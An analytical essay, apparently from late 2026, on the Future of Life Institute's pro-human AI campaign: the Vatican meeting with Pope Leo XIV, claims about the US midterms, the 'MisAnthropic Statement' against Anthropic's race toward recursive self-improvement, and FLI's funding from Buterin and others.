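Pope Leo XIV called AI one of the biggest challenges facing humanity within days of his election in May 2025, and a year later he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to it. He asked for strong regulation and a slowdown. On 28 September he told reporters that experts' concerns were not "fake news", although he wasn't in "panic mode" (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*).

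Tegmark went to the Vatican on 30 October for a meeting that FLI and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, had organised so that the Vatican's AI commission could question experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, writes in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) that Tegmark made recommendations for the commission at a small private session before the group met the Pope. Tegmark said that the Vatican could use its moral leadership to steer AI onto a "better pro-human path", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Stuart Russell said more bluntly that AI developers admit there is a good chance that every human being will die if they succeed.

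In his own speech, Leo said that people can still choose what becomes of AI, that machines are tools and should not have legal personhood, that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to them, and that everyone should share in the benefits. He said the most urgent need is for international institutions that can put known ethical principles into practice, with "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" (Newsday, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026).

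Leo's five points overlap a good deal with the Declaration, especially on personhood. But in all five he referred to his encyclical, which he had published five months before the meeting. FLI published the Declaration two months before the encyclical, so it may have had some influence, but the Church already held that people are not machines. None of the five points calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI gained a hearing before the commission and a public association with the Pope. Anthropic had received much the same in May, when its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the Vatican involved the company as part of a decade-long effort to talk with Silicon Valley.

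### "The pro-human movement is winning"

Two days after the midterm elections of 3 November, FLI's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, said that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in both strongly Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley.

Kleinman named no candidates, races or sums of money. A fair test would start by listing, before election day, the candidates who campaigned for AI regulation and those whose campaigns the industry paid for. It would then compare both groups' results with the usual party vote in their states, to see whether the first group did better than expected and the second worse. Without that comparison, a list of winners who favoured regulation would prove very little. When 69 per cent of likely voters support even a prohibition on superintelligence,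 sensible candidates in both parties will say they want rules for AI, and some will win for unrelated reasons.

Laws are easier to count, and the movement had not done well at passing them. Florida's AI bill had failed twice, similar bills had stalled in other Republican-led states, and the bill from Sanders and Casar had not become law. The best evidence for Kleinman is that Republicans in the Florida Senate voted almost unanimously for AI rules that a president of their own party opposed. The candidates who won in November take office in January 2027, and their votes will be a better test than his statement.

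### The MisAnthropic Statement

Tegmark's language about AI companies had become much harsher by November 2026. In 2023 he told Lex Fridman that commercial pressure trapped executives who wanted to go more slowly. On 18 November he accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces", warning the public about recursive self-improvement while telling investors that it was the company's "competitive advantage". He called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies endangering everyone to enrich themselves", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

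He was explaining why he had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published that day. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

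Other signatories included Aguirre, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good. Verdon could sign because the statement asks people to reject one company's power, without asking anybody to stop building AI. The list is therefore good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they support a prohibition.

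FLI backed the accusation with some of Anthropic's own documents. Before selling shares, the company had to describe its business and risks in a public filing. It disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of its own code, and that the company might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI. FLI also cited a report by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI had nearly doubled the speed of development. In February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause unsafe development.

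Since its early years, Anthropic has defended a bet that if powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front than to leave the lead to others. This matches the 20 per cent risk case in the earlier two-developer example, where a developer does better to race if its rival is racing. Amodei also wants rules that bind everyone. Wagman (2026) reports him saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" and that people like him shouldn't be the ones deciding the technology's future. Olah said at the Vatican that AI companies work within incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". According to Catholic Times (2026), he asked religious communities, scholars and governments to look closely at the technology and push events in a better direction.

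Anthropic admits most of what its critics say about incentives but disagrees with them about what follows. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gave the Omega Team much the same reasoning as Anthropic's. A company whose influence depends on being ahead always has a reason to continue, and shareholders who have paid for rapid progress give it another. But Tegmark had also told Fridman that an executive who slows down alone only loses ground to competitors. Aguirre partly addresses this problem by advising Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that make its rivals stop too.

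Calling Anthropic "most guilty of all" compares it with its competitors, but nearly all of FLI's evidence is about Anthropic. The company's filing shows how far it has got, but not whether its competitors are further behind or have just disclosed less.

FLI was also careless with words. It wrote that "experts agree" that racing towards recursive self-improvement will produce uncontrollable systems and could cost millions of lives, while on the same page Aguirre spoke of "most experts" and billions of lives. Many experts are worried, but surveys of AI researchers show that they are far from agreeing. Tegmark said that Anthropic's executives warn that self-improvement "will" create uncontrollable systems, but Amodei had written that it "could" outrun people's ability to control them. FLI also quoted the statement as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but those words do not appear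 in the published text. These errors are small, but they make it easier for Trump and others to dismiss the whole subject as a scare.

### Who pays

FLI can afford all this mainly because of a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-creator who also paid for FLI's research fellowships, gave the institute Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, which it valued at about $665 million on its tax return. The advertising budget of $8 million is about 1.2 per cent of that sum. Elon Musk's 2015 gift, which paid for most of FLI's first grants, was $10 million.

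FLI has enough money that it doesn't need to please AI companies, and it can criticise former allies such as Musk. The campaign group Ekō opens its public petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* by accusing "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of racing to conquer AI. But FLI doesn't need thousands of small donors either, so its spending doesn't show how many people support it.

Other wealthy supporters include Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, who endorsed the Declaration. Aguirre also co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations, with Frank McCourt, the businessman who founded Project Liberty. Its steering committee includes FLI, Project Liberty and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The coalition plans to design its own "pro-human AI stack", create demand for better AI products,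 and run campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

A donor who pays for alternative AI systems has an interest in rules that hold back the largest companies, much as those companies have an interest in weak rules. Donors also help decide which messages reach the public. A campaign that chooses its messages by how well they move people will run more advertisements about dangers to children than about recursive self-improvement, whichever Tegmark considers the greater danger. But the teachers' and actors' unions have their own members and income. They had reasons to worry about AI before FLI invited them to New Orleans, and they can leave if the campaign stops serving their members.
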